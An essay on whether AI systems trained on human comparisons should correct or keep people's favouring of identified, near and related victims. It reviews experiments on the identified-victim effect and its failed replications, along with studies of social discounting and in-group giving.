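# Should AI systems that learn human values correct or keep our favouring of near and identified people?

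## The question and the ideas it rests on

Many people give more help to a victim they can identify than to one they know only as part of a total, and more to relatives, neighbours and compatriots than to strangers far away, even when the need is equal. Economists have discussed the preference for identified victims since 1968, and philosophers have argued for far longer about what people owe to those close to them. Developers now train many AI systems on human choices, and a system trained on choices that favour near and identified people can come to favour them too. Its designers then have to decide whether to correct this preference as an error or keep it as a value.

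Suppose a foundation asks an AI system for advice on a grant. The money can treat one sick child, whose name and photograph are in the file, or pay for a prevention programme that will save eight children. Nobody can tell in advance which eight would otherwise die. The foundation's staff have no connection with any of the nine children. The developers trained the system on the judgements of human raters, most of whom favoured the named child. Should the system recommend the named child?

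This case assumes that most raters favour the named child, and real majorities of that kind are not easy to find. In *The "Identified Victim" Effect* (2005), the source of the one-or-eight design, Kogut and Ritov asked students in Jerusalem to help pay for a drug that would save either one sick child or eight. Students offered more for the one child than for the eight when the request included names, ages and photographs, but no student saw both options. Wiss, Andersson and colleagues tested a closer match to this case in *The influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making* (2015). They told participants that a dose of measles vaccine would go to a named, photographed five-year-old boy unless the participant redirected the money to five unnamed children, and the answers led to real donations. In Sweden 27% kept the dose for the boy, and in the United States 49% did.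 The American figure was 54% when the boy was described first and 44% when the five were. A majority for the named child is therefore possible, but it would be somewhat unusual, and probably more so if the alternative were saving eight children.

### Identified and statistical lives

The contrast between the one child and the eight goes back to the American economist Thomas Schelling and his 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, quote his illustration. A brown-haired girl of six could live until Christmas if somebody paid for a costly operation, and as soon as the public hears of her, the post office is "swamped with nickels and dimes". Then a report comes out that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate and preventable deaths will rise very slightly. Few people, Schelling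 thought, would shed a tear or reach for their checkbooks. The girl's is an identified life, and the people who would die in the worse hospitals are statistical lives. (Schelling stacked the example. The girl gains only the months until Christmas.)

According to Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, Schelling wanted a way to value public spending on safety without pricing any particular person's life, so he used what people will pay for small reductions in risk. In Banzhaf's example, cleaner air lowers the risk of early death by one in 500,000 for each of a million residents. The policy should save two lives, but each resident considers only a tiny change in risk. Schelling asked "Worth to whom?" and answered that it was the people who may die. The grant case does not fit that answer, because the raters are neither the nine children nor their parents.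 Their choices show how onlookers respond to other people's danger.

A decision-maker can identify someone just by picking them out, without learning anything about them, such as a name, face or story. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) reports a laboratory study in which participants who had kept $10 could share it with someone who had lost the same amount. Some drew the recipient's number just before deciding how much to give, and others just after. People gave more when the draw came first, even though nobody ever found out who the recipient was.

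Writers use "statistical" in different senses. Most use it for anyone whom nobody can pick out when the decision is made, so the eight children in the grant case are statistical victims in that sense. Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, uses the word more narrowly. He counts a person as identified if the decision-maker has in some way picked them out before acting. Of the others, some will become known afterwards, and some never will, but only because records or instruments fall short. In other cases there may be no fact to discover. After a mass vaccination, for example, perhaps nothing settles exactly who would have died without it. Żuradzki calls only people in this last group "statistical", and he knew of no experiment that tested whether people react differently to these different kinds.

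### How a system learns values from comparisons

Designers could try to write down what the adviser should aim at, an approach that caused problems long before machine learning. Banzhaf recounts how the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, computed the best mix of bombs and bombers for a strike on the Soviet Union in a study completed in 1950. RAND's analysts gave no weight to the lives of the air crews, which they did not see how to quantify. Partly for that reason, they recommended sending large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, which infuriated the Air Force.

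The alternative is value learning, in which developers infer what people want or value from their choices, ratings or statements, and build a system that acts on the result. With language models, they commonly begin by collecting comparisons. A rater reads two draft recommendations for the same grant, one for the named child and one for the eight, and marks the better draft. The developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which can score any possible output, until the drafts raters preferred tend to score higher than the drafts they rejected. Then they train a second model, called the policy, to write text that the reward model scores highly, using those scores in place of raters' judgments on grants the raters never saw. The foundation consults the policy.

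If most raters preferred the draft that recommended the named child, the policy will tend to recommend the named child too. How far this tendency spreads depends on which features of the drafts the reward model learned to score highly. These might be the name or the photograph, or only the warmer prose that a story about one child allows.

A comparison also leaves out the rater's reasons, so raters who choose the child for different reasons produce the same data. One may be moved by the photograph and regret the choice a few hours later. Another may believe that a child whose face we know has a claim on us. A third may doubt that the programme would really save eight, and a fourth may have grown up in the child's town.

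### Four kinds of unequal concern

The named child differs from the eight both in having a name and in being one person rather than eight, and writers on the subject often fail to separate these differences. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, treat the identified victim effect as an umbrella term for several phenomena that scholars tend to confound.

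Changing the case separates them. If all eight children have names and photographs, only the difference in number remains. The singularity effect is a greater willingness to help one identified person than a group of identified people. *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005) found it when different people judged the single child and the group, and found the opposite preference when the same people had to choose between them. Wiss and colleagues also ran a version in which no child was named, and 34% of their Swedish participants and 36% of the Americans still gave the vaccine to one child over five. Identification cannot explain those choices. Some of them may reflect singularity, but the dose was already going to the one child, and reluctance to take it away would produce the same answer.

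If the child were moved to a hospital down the road from the foundation's office, she would be physically near. If she stayed where she is but were the director's niece or a fellow citizen, she would be related to the director or a member of the same group. Psychologists often use "proximity effect" for all of these cases, since "near" can mean near in space, socially close or in the same group. These usually go together, because families tend to live close by and neighbours tend to share a nationality. But a sister may emigrate, and a tourist who collapses on the pavement in front of us is a stranger. Philosophers also need to distinguish these kinds of nearness. Jeske (2019), in *Notes to Special Obligations*, asks for an account of special relationships that rules out "mere causal proximity".

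Evidence for one of these leanings is therefore not evidence for the others. The large American experiment by Majumder and colleagues found no sign that identifying recipients or presenting only one made people more willing to give, but it found that people favoured members of their own group.

### Two senses of "bias"

Researchers in several fields call such leanings biases, but they use the word in different ways. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early and still misses the deadline. The student misjudged how long the work would take, so an observer should not infer that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. This kind of bias is a gap between what people do and what they value, and a system that allows for it gives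 them more of what they want.

Other authors measure choices against a moral standard. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) describes valuing lives equally as the norm "from a utilitarian perspective". Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that does the most good overall, with everyone's good counting the same. Small (2010) uses the term "sympathy bias" because the resources given to a single identified victim could save more lives if donors spread them out. Bias in this sense is a departure from what is right, so people can be biased while doing exactly what they value.

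Two raters might both pick the named child for different reasons. The first cares only about saving as many children as possible but was swayed by the photograph, so she has made a mistake by her own standards, whatever the truth about morality. The second believes, after careful thought, that a child whose face we know has a stronger claim, so his choice is consistent with his values. A utilitarian will still say that he is morally mistaken, and he will disagree.

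Jenni and Loewenstein ask both whether the effect is defensible and whether people still value identified lives more after reflection. They found scholars divided on the first question. Some deplored the effect as irrational, while the philosopher Allan Gibbard held that it is immoral not to act when identifiable lives can be saved. Jenni and Loewenstein thought the answer depends partly on what causes the effect. If people favour the named child because the details are vivid, a policy of following that preference makes aid depend on media coverage. People may instead be responding to proportions, since treating the girl saves everyone in her "group" of one, whereas eight is a small fraction of all the children at risk. But groups can be drawn almost at will. For example, a disease that kills everyone in a susceptible tenth of the population kills as many people as one that kills a tenth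 of everybody.

The difference matters to a designer because correcting the first rater's choice carries out her wishes better than her own click did, whereas correcting the second rater's choice overrules him on behalf of a moral view that somebody has to defend. Żuradzki argues that we should settle whether identifiability matters morally before we try to debias people, and he finds the main arguments that it does unconvincing. It seems right to settle that question before correcting a reward model too.

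### Partiality and special obligation

Partiality is special concern for oneself or for people with whom one has a particular relationship. People often claim a duty to show it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* defines special obligations as those owed to some subset of persons, whereas natural duties are owed to all persons simply as persons. Its examples include obligations to friends, family, colleagues, fellow citizens and people we have made promises to. *The Possibility of Special Duties* (1986) traces such a duty to who the agent is, how the agent is linked to others or what the agent has done, so it binds only that agent. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) point out in *Duties of special relationship* that it can hold even when breaking it would do more good. That is why special obligations are a standard objection to utilitarianism, though Chappell and Meissner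 (2023), in *The special obligations objection*, explore how far an impartial utilitarian can make room for them.

The question rests partly on the distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral value. An agent-relative value refers to the person who holds it. "My child should be safe" gives every parent a different aim, so two parents with one dose of medicine between them will each want it for their own child. "Children should be safe" is agent-neutral and gives everyone the same aim. The difference causes a problem when a system pools the judgements of many people. If a thousand raters each put their own child first, they endorse the same sentence but have different aims, and the system has no child of its own. Its designers must decide whose children, if anyone's, it should favour.

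Favouring identified people raises no such puzzle about whose child it is, but special obligations don't support it either. The girl in the grant file is a stranger to the foundation and to the raters, and nobody has promised her anything. If she should come first, it must be because she is identified. But people are always identified to somebody, and another foundation may have a different child's photograph on its desk, which makes it difficult to defend an agent-neutral rule that identified people come before statistical ones.

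### The possible answers

Designers might correct both preferences. Their system would recommend the eight and give no extra weight to kinship, group membership or distance for any user. This option suits people who think impartial morality is true, or who expect that raters would reject both preferences on reflection. But if a father asked how to spend his savings on his daughter, the assistant would weigh her interests against those of every other child in the world.

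Designers might instead keep both and use the raters' judgments unchanged. This is attractive because no designer then imposes a moral theory on the public. But the eight children lose out to a preference that some of the raters may no longer hold the next morning.

A third option is to keep one leaning and correct the other. The usual version would keep the favouring of near people, or at least of people we have a relationship with, since special obligations offer a justification that seeing someone's photograph does not. It is also coherent to keep only the favouring of identified people. An official who hands out public money should ignore the fact that an applicant is her cousin, but someone might think she may still respond to the particular person in front of her.

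Finally, the answer might depend on the system's role. An assistant that works for a mother can put her child first, much as her lawyer puts her interests first, but the same model advising a health ministry should not. If the foundation has told its donors that it will save as many children as it can, its adviser should recommend the eight. Role seems to matter more for whether a system may favour near people than for whether it may favour identified ones, because few roles exist to favour people whose names we know. A doctor's role may be an exception, since most patients expect the doctor to attend to the person in the room rather than to next year's admissions.

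## How much identifying a victim changes what people give

In 1987, eighteen-month-old Jessica McClure spent 58 hours in a well in Texas, and Americans sent her family more than $700,000. Since Schelling's essay, writers on public policy had assumed that people respond this way to identified victims but not to statistical ones. Jenni and Loewenstein believed they were the first to test this assumption systematically. The test was difficult because a girl in a well differs in several ways from a child who may be hurt next year, and any of those differences might explain the donations.

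### Four possible causes

Jenni and Loewenstein's friends and colleagues usually explained the effect by vividness. Television shows the girl's parents and the rescue as it happens, and concrete stories tend to influence people more than statistics do. A less obvious explanation is certainty. The girl will die if nobody acts, while a safety measure prevents deaths that were only probable, and people mind a sure loss more than a gamble with the same average loss. Most would rather face an even chance of losing $100 than lose $50 for certain. Timing might matter too. People make decisions about rescue after the accident (ex post), when whoever refuses can be blamed, and decisions about prevention before it (ex ante).

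The remaining possible explanation is the share of the group at risk that a rescue would save. When one girl is trapped in a well, rescuing her saves the whole group. If 120 people will die in air crashes this year, they are a tiny share of the millions of passengers at risk, but once a plane carrying 120 people has crashed, those 120 are the whole group.

In real cases these causes occur together, since a victim who is certain to die also makes up the whole of her own group. To separate them, Jenni and Loewenstein wrote pairs of scenarios that differed in one cause and matched on the other three. They gave the scenarios to 127 students, shoppers and campus visitors. Eighty-six rated how important it was to remove each risk, with the two halves of each pair scattered among other questions. The other 41 saw each pair together and said which risk mattered more, or that both mattered equally.

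For three of the four causes, the most common answer was "equally". Eight people rated the rescue of a young secretary, driving alone to spend the weekend with her parents, above the rescue of "a person", and 13 did the opposite. People put dealing with contaminated yogurt that was certain to kill ten people above dealing with an allergy expected to kill about ten, by 26 to 6 in the ratings but only 11 to 8 when they saw the two together. On timing, the raters leaned towards prevention, the opposite of what would explain the effect. Only the share of people saved made a clear difference both in the ratings and side by side. People favoured a programme that would save all 25 people who die each year at one road interchange over one that would save 25 of the 50,000 who die on American roads, by 44 to 13 in the ratings and 21 to 3 side by side.

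A second study, with 121 adults at Pittsburgh airport, first tested whether the effect existed. Participants imagined running a hospital and refusing either an expensive treatment with a 0.1% chance of saving a child with lead poisoning, or a screening programme for a community where there was a 0.1% chance that any child would be exposed to a fatal dose. In both cases a child then died. Participants felt more responsible for the child in the hospital.

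When Jenni and Loewenstein varied the possible causes separately, most of the effect disappeared again. They wrote a news story about somebody trapped in a garage after an earthquake, and asked how strongly readers would support closing a busy freeway to protect the victim. Adding a name, a job and quotations from relatives made no significant difference, and neither did adding a photograph or varying certainty or timing. But people gave higher priority to a pedestrian overpass that would save two lives a year when those were two of the four deaths at that junction than when they were two of 1,700 in Pennsylvania. This difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .06).

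Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that the share of people at risk who would be saved might explain the whole effect. That seems too strong, because their participants only rated importance and spent no money. They also admitted that people may rate a scheme to end all deaths at one interchange more highly because it sounds more likely to work. But if they were right, a foundation could shift its raters' answers without naming anyone, by describing the eight children as all the children who would otherwise die in a certain district.

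### Identification without description

Small and Loewenstein doubted that proportions were the full explanation. They also pointed out that any description, even a first name, gives people something to like or dislike, so a study that adds details about a victim can't isolate the effect of identification. They solved this by determining the recipient without saying anything about who it was.

In a laboratory game, the 39 people who drew the recipient's number before deciding how much to share gave an average of $3.42 of their $10, compared with $2.12 for the 37 who drew it afterwards. About the same proportion of each group gave something, but 46% of those who drew the number first gave at least half, compared with 19% of those who drew it afterwards.

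In the field study, people in public places around Pittsburgh earned $5 for an unrelated survey and then received a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes with poor families. The letter described four families on the waiting list. In one version the charity had already chosen which of them would get the next house, and in the other it had yet to choose. Neither version identified the family. Donors gave $2.93 on average when the charity had chosen and $2.33 when it had not. The share of people who gave anything was 70% in the first case and 57% in the second.

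The share of people saved doesn't obviously explain these results, because one recipient from the same small pool benefits either way. But the evidence is not strong. The p-values (the chance of a gap at least this large if determining the recipient made no difference) were .02 and .05. In the laboratory study, Small and Loewenstein also assigned people to the two conditions in blocks of ten, so there were fewer independent observations than participants.

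### One girl or millions of people

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic studied what happens when people think harder about charitable gifts. They paid people on and around a Pennsylvania campus $5 to complete a survey, then handed them a request from the charity Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a desperately poor seven-year-old in Mali, and saw her picture. Others read statistics about hunger in Malawi, Zambia, Angola and Ethiopia. People could put any of their $5 in an envelope, and the charity received what they gave.

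In one study of 121 participants, half first read a short lesson saying that people typically react more strongly to specific people with problems than to statistics, with Baby Jessica as the example. In another study, of 165 participants, everyone first answered a few questions that were either calculations, such as how far an object travels in 360 seconds, or about feelings, such as what the word "baby" brings to mind.

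| What people read or did first | Average gift to Rokia | Average gift after statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Lesson about the effect | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| Sums | $1.19 | $1.54 |

The lesson cut the gift to Rokia by more than half and left the gift to the millions of people in the statistics almost unchanged. Doing the sums, rather than answering the questions about feelings, had much the same result. In a further study, 159 people gave on average $2.38 when the letter described only Rokia, $1.14 when it gave only the statistics, and $1.43 when it included both. Small and colleagues also checked whether the lesson had implied that people give "too much" to individuals. They reworded it for 99 new participants to say that people react less to statistics, and the wording made no significant difference.

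Their explanation is that sympathy comes quickly and attaches to individuals, so deliberate thought can suppress it but can't easily create it for a statistic. The participants' reports support this only in part. Feelings and gifts were most strongly correlated among people who read about Rokia without the lesson (.55, against .33 to .39 in the other groups). But people who read about her did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics.

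The two letters also differ in much more than identification. One describes a girl whose life a gift will change, and the other describes famine and displacement across four countries, where $5 seems to make little difference. Small and colleagues designed the arithmetic study partly to avoid this problem, since doing sums about moving objects shouldn't change how large a famine seems.

Whether the lesson does harm depends on whether the total to be given is fixed. Small and colleagues regretted its effect because total giving fell. But when a foundation has a fixed grant to award, whatever it doesn't spend on the named child goes to the prevention programme. Raters who had read the lesson would probably treat the two more equally, without reducing the total given.

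### One child or eight

In the second of their studies on a drug for sick children, Kogut and Ritov asked students for hypothetical offers to help one child or eight. To separate the effect of identification from that of number, they gave only some students the children's details and pictures. Students offered an average of 53 (in local currency) for the identified single child and 36 for the unidentified one, according to figures reported by Majumder and colleagues. Identification seemed to lower offers for the group, which averaged 30 for the identified eight and 45 for the unidentified eight, but that difference was not significant.

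Neither identification nor the number of victims had an overall effect in this study. Kogut and Ritov found an interaction between the two (p = .009), in which identifying details increased hypothetical contributions for a single child but not for a group. Students also reported the most distress when the victim was single and identified. In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues explain such results by saying that we see one person, unlike a group, as a coherent unit, and so form a stronger impression of that person. Kogut and Ritov also reported the singularity effect for real contributions in their other 2005 paper.

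These studies were small, with 26 to 30 students in each of the four groups. Among students who read about the single unidentified child, the standard deviation of the offers was almost twice the average.

### The larger studies

A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley pooled 41 effects from 22 experiments. As Majumder and colleagues report, the average correlation between identifying a victim and helping was r = .05, and the three studies with the most statistical power showed almost no effect. One of them, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of .004. Lee and Feeley thought the effect was more reliable under certain conditions, such as when the appeal showed a photograph of one child in poverty.

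Donations in the first Rokia study had a standard deviation of about $2, so a correlation of .05 would mean that the identified victim receives about 20 cents more. The actual gap in that study, among people who had not read the lesson, was $1.66.

Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed Lee and Feeley's collection in 2023 and adjusted for publication bias, the tendency of journals and authors to publish positive results and leave null ones unpublished. Their estimate was r = .002, which is less than one cent on the same scale. They also reported a Bayes factor of 14.93 for no effect, so the data were about fifteen times as probable if the effect did not exist as if it did. I would not read .002 as a precise measurement, because the method averages over several statistical models, including some that fix the effect at zero, which pulls the estimate towards zero.

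The same three researchers ran a new version of the Rokia experiment and found no effect of identifying the victim. The FORRT replication atlas lists this as the only recorded replication of Small and colleagues' paper, and gives the share of variation explained by identification as .000, with an upper limit of .003.

Majumder and colleagues then repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study with 1,835 American online workers after exclusions, about 930 of them in the four groups that matched the original. Participants imagined that they had just earned $5 and said how much of it they would give. They offered $2.75 for the identified single child, $2.85 for the unidentified one, $2.72 for the identified eight and $2.70 for the unidentified eight. Neither identification nor the number of children had an effect, and the interaction that Kogut and Ritov had reported was absent. Distress and sympathy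 did not differ between these groups either.

These replications rule out an effect near the original size, but not one as small as Lee and Feeley's correlation of .05, which falls just inside both studies' margins of error.

In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024) tried three ways to produce the effect. The team were not sceptics, since Västfjäll had co-written *Compassion Fade*. They asked Americans to imagine donating towards Christmas gifts for 20 poor kindergarten children. Adding a girl's picture made no significant difference among 984 people, and neither did adding her picture, name, age and a short story among 1,194. Asking participants to form a vivid mental image of a child without a present on Christmas day raised distress and sympathy among 1,500 people, but not the amounts they offered.

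Moche and colleagues next used material that had produced a robust effect before. Some participants read general information about a hospital's work on childhood cancer, and others read a letter from the parents of a girl who had died of it. The letter caused more distress, and its readers offered an average of $56, compared with $71 in the other group. This may be weak evidence about identified victims, since a donation could no longer help the girl in the letter.

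Other researchers have also had trouble finding the effect. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) found no significant difference between appeals about one person and appeals about many. Majumder and colleagues list more than a dozen recent papers with null or mixed results. These include *Giving (in) to help an identified person* (Vu, Molho and colleagues, 2023), which found that identification had no effect on altruism. In one of the listed papers, three adults attracted more help than one, the opposite of a singularity effect.

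The newest survey of the evidence is consistent with this. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a working paper by René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam on which findings about giving replicate. About 60% of replications reached the same conclusion as the original study. The identified-victim effect did not replicate, either in field experiments or in a registered report, a type of study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the result.

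### Why the results conflict

Real money seems unlikely to restore the effect. Small and her colleagues let people give away real dollars, while Majumder's and Moche's participants only imagined giving, and sympathy might matter only when the decision is real. But Kogut and Ritov's second study was hypothetical too, and the field experiments that Lake mentions failed to show the effect. Majumder and colleagues also cite a Swedish sample in which a singularity effect appeared in what people said they would give but not in what they gave.

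The samples also differ. Small and colleagues' donors were on a campus and handed an envelope back to a person, whereas the later participants clicked through a short survey at home. A photograph may have less effect on a screen. Majumder and colleagues reply that online American samples usually give results close to those from representative samples. The objection hardly matters for a designer, because the people who compare drafts for a developer also mostly work on screens.

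Majumder and colleagues raise a third possibility, that their scale was too short. Many participants chose the maximum of $5, so the limit may have hidden some differences. However, Small and colleagues found a large gap using the same $0 to $5 range.

Publication bias combined with small samples explains more than any of these. With 30 people in each of two groups, a difference has to reach about half a standard deviation to count as significant. If the true effect is a tenth of that size or less, most such studies will find no significant difference and stay unpublished, and the few that do find one will greatly exaggerate the effect. Bekkers and colleagues also found that, among the papers they could check automatically, 13% contained an error that changed whether a result was significant, and 70% of those errors favoured the authors' hypothesis.

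The null results are strong evidence that names and photographs add little, but much weaker evidence about the difference that Small and Loewenstein isolated, between someone whom chance or a charity has already picked out and someone whom nobody has. In Majumder's study the unidentified child was already ill and in a medical centre, and Moche's 20 children already attended the kindergarten, so the victims were determined and the researchers varied only how much donors knew about them. The eight children in the grant case are undetermined, and the direct evidence comparing determined with undetermined victims is still mainly two modest studies from Pittsburgh.

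### If the average effect is near zero

Suppose the foundation's developers read only the Rokia studies and decided to correct for the bias towards identified victims reported there. They might lower the score of every draft that recommends a named child by enough to cancel the bias they expected. If their raters had no such bias, the correction would create one against named children, and the adviser would turn down some of them because their files included a photograph.

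If half of the raters favour the one child when the file contains no name, a correlation of .05 means that about 55% favour her when it does. A correlation of .002 means 50.2%, a difference no developer would notice. It makes sense to measure the preference before correcting it, by giving some raters the file with the name and photograph and others the same file without them. This takes more raters than most of the original experiments had participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55%, developers would need about 1,600 people for each version.

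An average effect near zero can also occur when groups respond in opposite ways. In the vaccine study by Wiss and colleagues, Americans chose one child over five more often when that child had a name and a photograph than when no child did, and Swedes did so less often. Some of this difference may be chance. If the difference is real, the preference a system learns will depend on where its developers recruit raters.

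Rating a draft also differs from giving money. Moche and colleagues found repeatedly that identification moved people's feelings and left their donations alone, perhaps because a donation has a price. A rater who prefers the more moving of two drafts pays nothing for it. None of these experiments asked people to judge written advice, so the effect on ratings could be larger than the effect on gifts. (Language models may also pick up the preference from sources other than raters, such as the fundraising appeals in their training text.)

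The raters' indifference to number may be a bigger problem for the foundation than the photograph. Majumder's participants offered about as much for one child as for eight, even though the drug cost $500,000 in either case. Majumder and colleagues remark that this looks like peculiar decision-making. Giving raters facts about effectiveness may not help much. Hornsey, Spence and Chapman, writing in *Nature Communications*, report a correlation of .42 between giving and how effective people think a charity is, but only .03 when researchers manipulated effectiveness. Raters like these would give the eight children too little weight even if none of the children were named, though people who see one victim and several side by side are less likely to do so.

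## How distance, kinship and group membership change what people give

Moving the named child to a hospital on the foundation's own street would change more than her physical distance from the staff. They could visit her, check her story with the doctors and see whether the money helped, and they might come to think of her as a neighbour. Experiments that separate these factors find quite different effects for physical distance, social closeness and group membership.

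### Distance in miles

Philosophers disagree about whether distance in itself weakens a duty to help. Peter Singer thinks it does not, and Frances Kamm thinks it sometimes does. Nagel and Waldmann, in *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation*, asked instead whether people feel less obliged to help a stranger who is farther away. They pointed out that people usually learn about nearby trouble more directly, that nearby victims more often belong to their own group, and that nearby help is more likely to work. A child drowning in a pond at one's feet and a child starving on another continent differ in all of these respects, so if people react to them differently, that doesn't show that distance itself is the reason.

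A clean test of the effect of distance changes only the distance. For example, every reader might learn of a sick compatriot through the same telephone call and be able to buy her the same drug by bank transfer, but half would be told that she is five miles away and half that she is 500 miles away. Nagel and Waldmann ran five experiments that separated distance from the factors that usually accompany it, and found that distance by itself did not influence people's judgments.

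The location of a helper's resources may matter more than the helper's own location. A woman on holiday in Spain might own a boat moored a few yards from someone drowning in Norway, and she could have it launched with one call to the harbour master. In *Spatial distance, availability of means, and moral obligation judgments*, Nagel and Waldmann (2013) varied where a person's means of helping were. Some participants compared cases and others judged one case alone. The study found that having the means close to the victim can strengthen the sense of obligation. This would make sense if people care about whether help will arrive, since a boat beside the victim is usually more useful than one in another port.

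These experiments concern what people think they ought to do. A study from Italy provides some evidence about their willingness to give. Kogut, Ritov and colleagues (2018), in *How far is the suffering?*, surveyed 135 students and former students of the University of Padua a week after the 2016 earthquake that killed 297 people in central Italy. Respondents were scattered around the country for the summer holidays. They reported where they had been when the earthquake struck and where they were now. Neither location's distance from the earthquake in kilometres predicted whether they were willing to donate, and both distances barely correlated with how distant people felt from the disaster (r = .10 and .07). The sample was small and the survey covered only one Italian earthquake, so this is weak evidence of no effect. Kogut and colleagues also suggest that some students may have been thinking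 of the distance from their family home.

Still, a designer who made a system ignore mileage as such would probably be overruling very few raters.

### Social closeness

Psychologists usually measure social closeness by rank. Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizability is not optional*, describe the standard task. Participants imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them. For a given person on the list, say the tenth, they choose between $85 for themselves and $75 for that person. They repeat the choice as the amount for themselves falls in $10 steps to $5 and the other person's stays at $75. Someone who keeps the money at $75 but gives it up at $65 has a crossover point of $70, which researchers treat as the amount she would forgo to get the tenth person $75.

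Jones and Rachlin, who introduced the task in *Social Discounting* (2006), found that this amount falls along a hyperbola as people become more distant:

v = V / (1 + kN)

Here N is the person's rank, and v is the amount the participant would forgo for that person. V is the undiscounted amount, the value of v when N is zero. Generosity falls faster when the constant k is larger.

*What Makes You Generous?*, a study of people in China, gives k as 0.074 for participants who grew up in cities and 0.044 for those who grew up in the countryside. If V is $75, a participant from the city group would forgo 75 / (1 + 0.074 × 10), or about $43, for the tenth person on the list.

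| Person's rank (N) | City upbringing (k = 0.074) | Rural upbringing (k = 0.044) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70 (93% of V) | $72 (96%) |
| 10 | $43 (57%) | $52 (69%) |
| 100 | $9 (12%) | $14 (19%) |

The amount halves when N equals 1/k, which is around the 14th person for the city group and the 23rd for the rural group. After that it falls slowly. An exponential curve falls by the same proportion at every step. If it started at the same V and also reached 57% at the tenth person, it would leave the hundredth person with 0.4%, or about 30 cents. *Quantitative Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting for Gains and Losses* reports that Jones and Rachlin found the hyperbola fitted their data better. So people whose giving follows the hyperbola distinguish sharply between a best friend and a colleague, but much less between an acquaintance and a stranger.

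The curve describes groups better than individuals. When the researchers in China averaged each participant's k, they got 0.19 for the city group and 0.11 for the rural group, about two and a half times the values fitted to the group averages. Some people hardly discount at all. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*, a study of people with a record of extraordinary altruism, found that these people value the welfare of distant others more than ordinary participants do.

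Every choice in the task is between money for the participant and money for somebody else, never between a friend and a stranger. The city group would forgo almost five times as much for the tenth person as for the hundredth, but this doesn't mean they would value one friend's gain as much as the gains of five near-strangers.

The formula also works badly for suffering. *Social discounting of pain* describes experiments in which participants endured pain to protect an anonymous person they would never meet again, and paid more to relieve another participant's pain than to relieve similar pain of their own. If they had discounted others' pain as people discount others' money, they would have let the stranger suffer to spare themselves. A k estimated from cash would therefore be a poor guide to how much raters care about sick children. It would hardly apply in the grant case anyway, because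 none of the nine children is on any rater's list of 100. It is more relevant to the father who asks an assistant how much of his savings to spend on his daughter.

### Relatives

People on the list may be close because they are loved or because they are family. The "kinship premium" is generosity towards relatives beyond what emotional closeness would predict. *Cross-cultural study of kinship premium and social discounting of generosity* (Liu, Derrington and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this premium differed between 51 students in Guangzhou and 51 in Lyon. Each student named real people at various ranks and split sums of 80 to 120 euros or yuan with them, in any proportion. The researchers then picked one decision at random and paid out a tenth of the amounts.

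The Chinese students gave more than the French to people close to them, and their generosity fell faster with distance. The whole difference came from giving to relatives. The two groups did not differ significantly in their generosity to people outside the family at any rank of closeness.

Some of this may reflect affection rather than kinship. On a 100-point scale where lower numbers meant closer, the Chinese students placed their fathers at 6.5 on average and the French students placed theirs at 20.1. Comparing students at the same rank therefore does not hold closeness constant, because two students can each rank someone first without feeling equally close to them. The distinction still matters, because a system that has learned to favour loved ones will give different advice about an estranged brother and a best friend than a system that has learned to favour relatives.

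### Outside the universities

Social discounting has replicated much more reliably than the identified-victim effect, but in a narrow range of people. Tiokhin and colleagues reviewed 43 groups of participants from 21 publications and found that 40 were American, university students or both. They then ran an adapted social discounting task, with real stakes worth half a day's to a full day's wage, among 40 American students, 200 villagers in Bangladesh and 44 people in a rural settlement in Indonesia.

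The American students gave less to more socially distant people, as usual. When the recipient was unrelated to the participant and needier, the estimated generosity score fell from 0.71 at rank 1 to about 0.41 at rank 20. In Bangladesh and Indonesia, the same change in rank changed the score by about 0.03 at most, which was not statistically significant. Villagers there responded to need instead, and gave less to people who were better off than themselves. When Tiokhin and colleagues asked for reasons, most participants at every site mentioned need. The United States was the only site where most mentioned relationships, compared with 15% in Bangladesh.

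Local norms might explain this. Villagers in Bangladesh told the researchers that people frown on giving to somebody who doesn't need it, because they see it as a way of signalling superiority. People in the Indonesian settlement expect anyone with a windfall to share it. Participants listed only people outside their own household, and the main analysis stopped at the 20th person, so the finding does not mean that these villagers treat their children like strangers. In Bangladesh 160 of the 200 participants gave nothing to anyone, which makes a pattern harder to detect, although the result was the same among the 40 who did give.

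The favouring of close people is probably common to most places in some form, but the formula and its k come largely from students.

### Compatriots and foreigners

The American replication of the sick-child study also tested group membership. Some participants read that the child or children were American, and others read that they were Russian and saw Russian names. The photographs, the illness and the drug's price were the same. Participants offered less imaginary money to the Russians, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (p = .002). This is equivalent to a correlation of about .12, more than twice Lee and Feeley's pooled estimate of .05 for the effect of identification. Participants also felt less distress, sympathy and responsibility for the Russian children.

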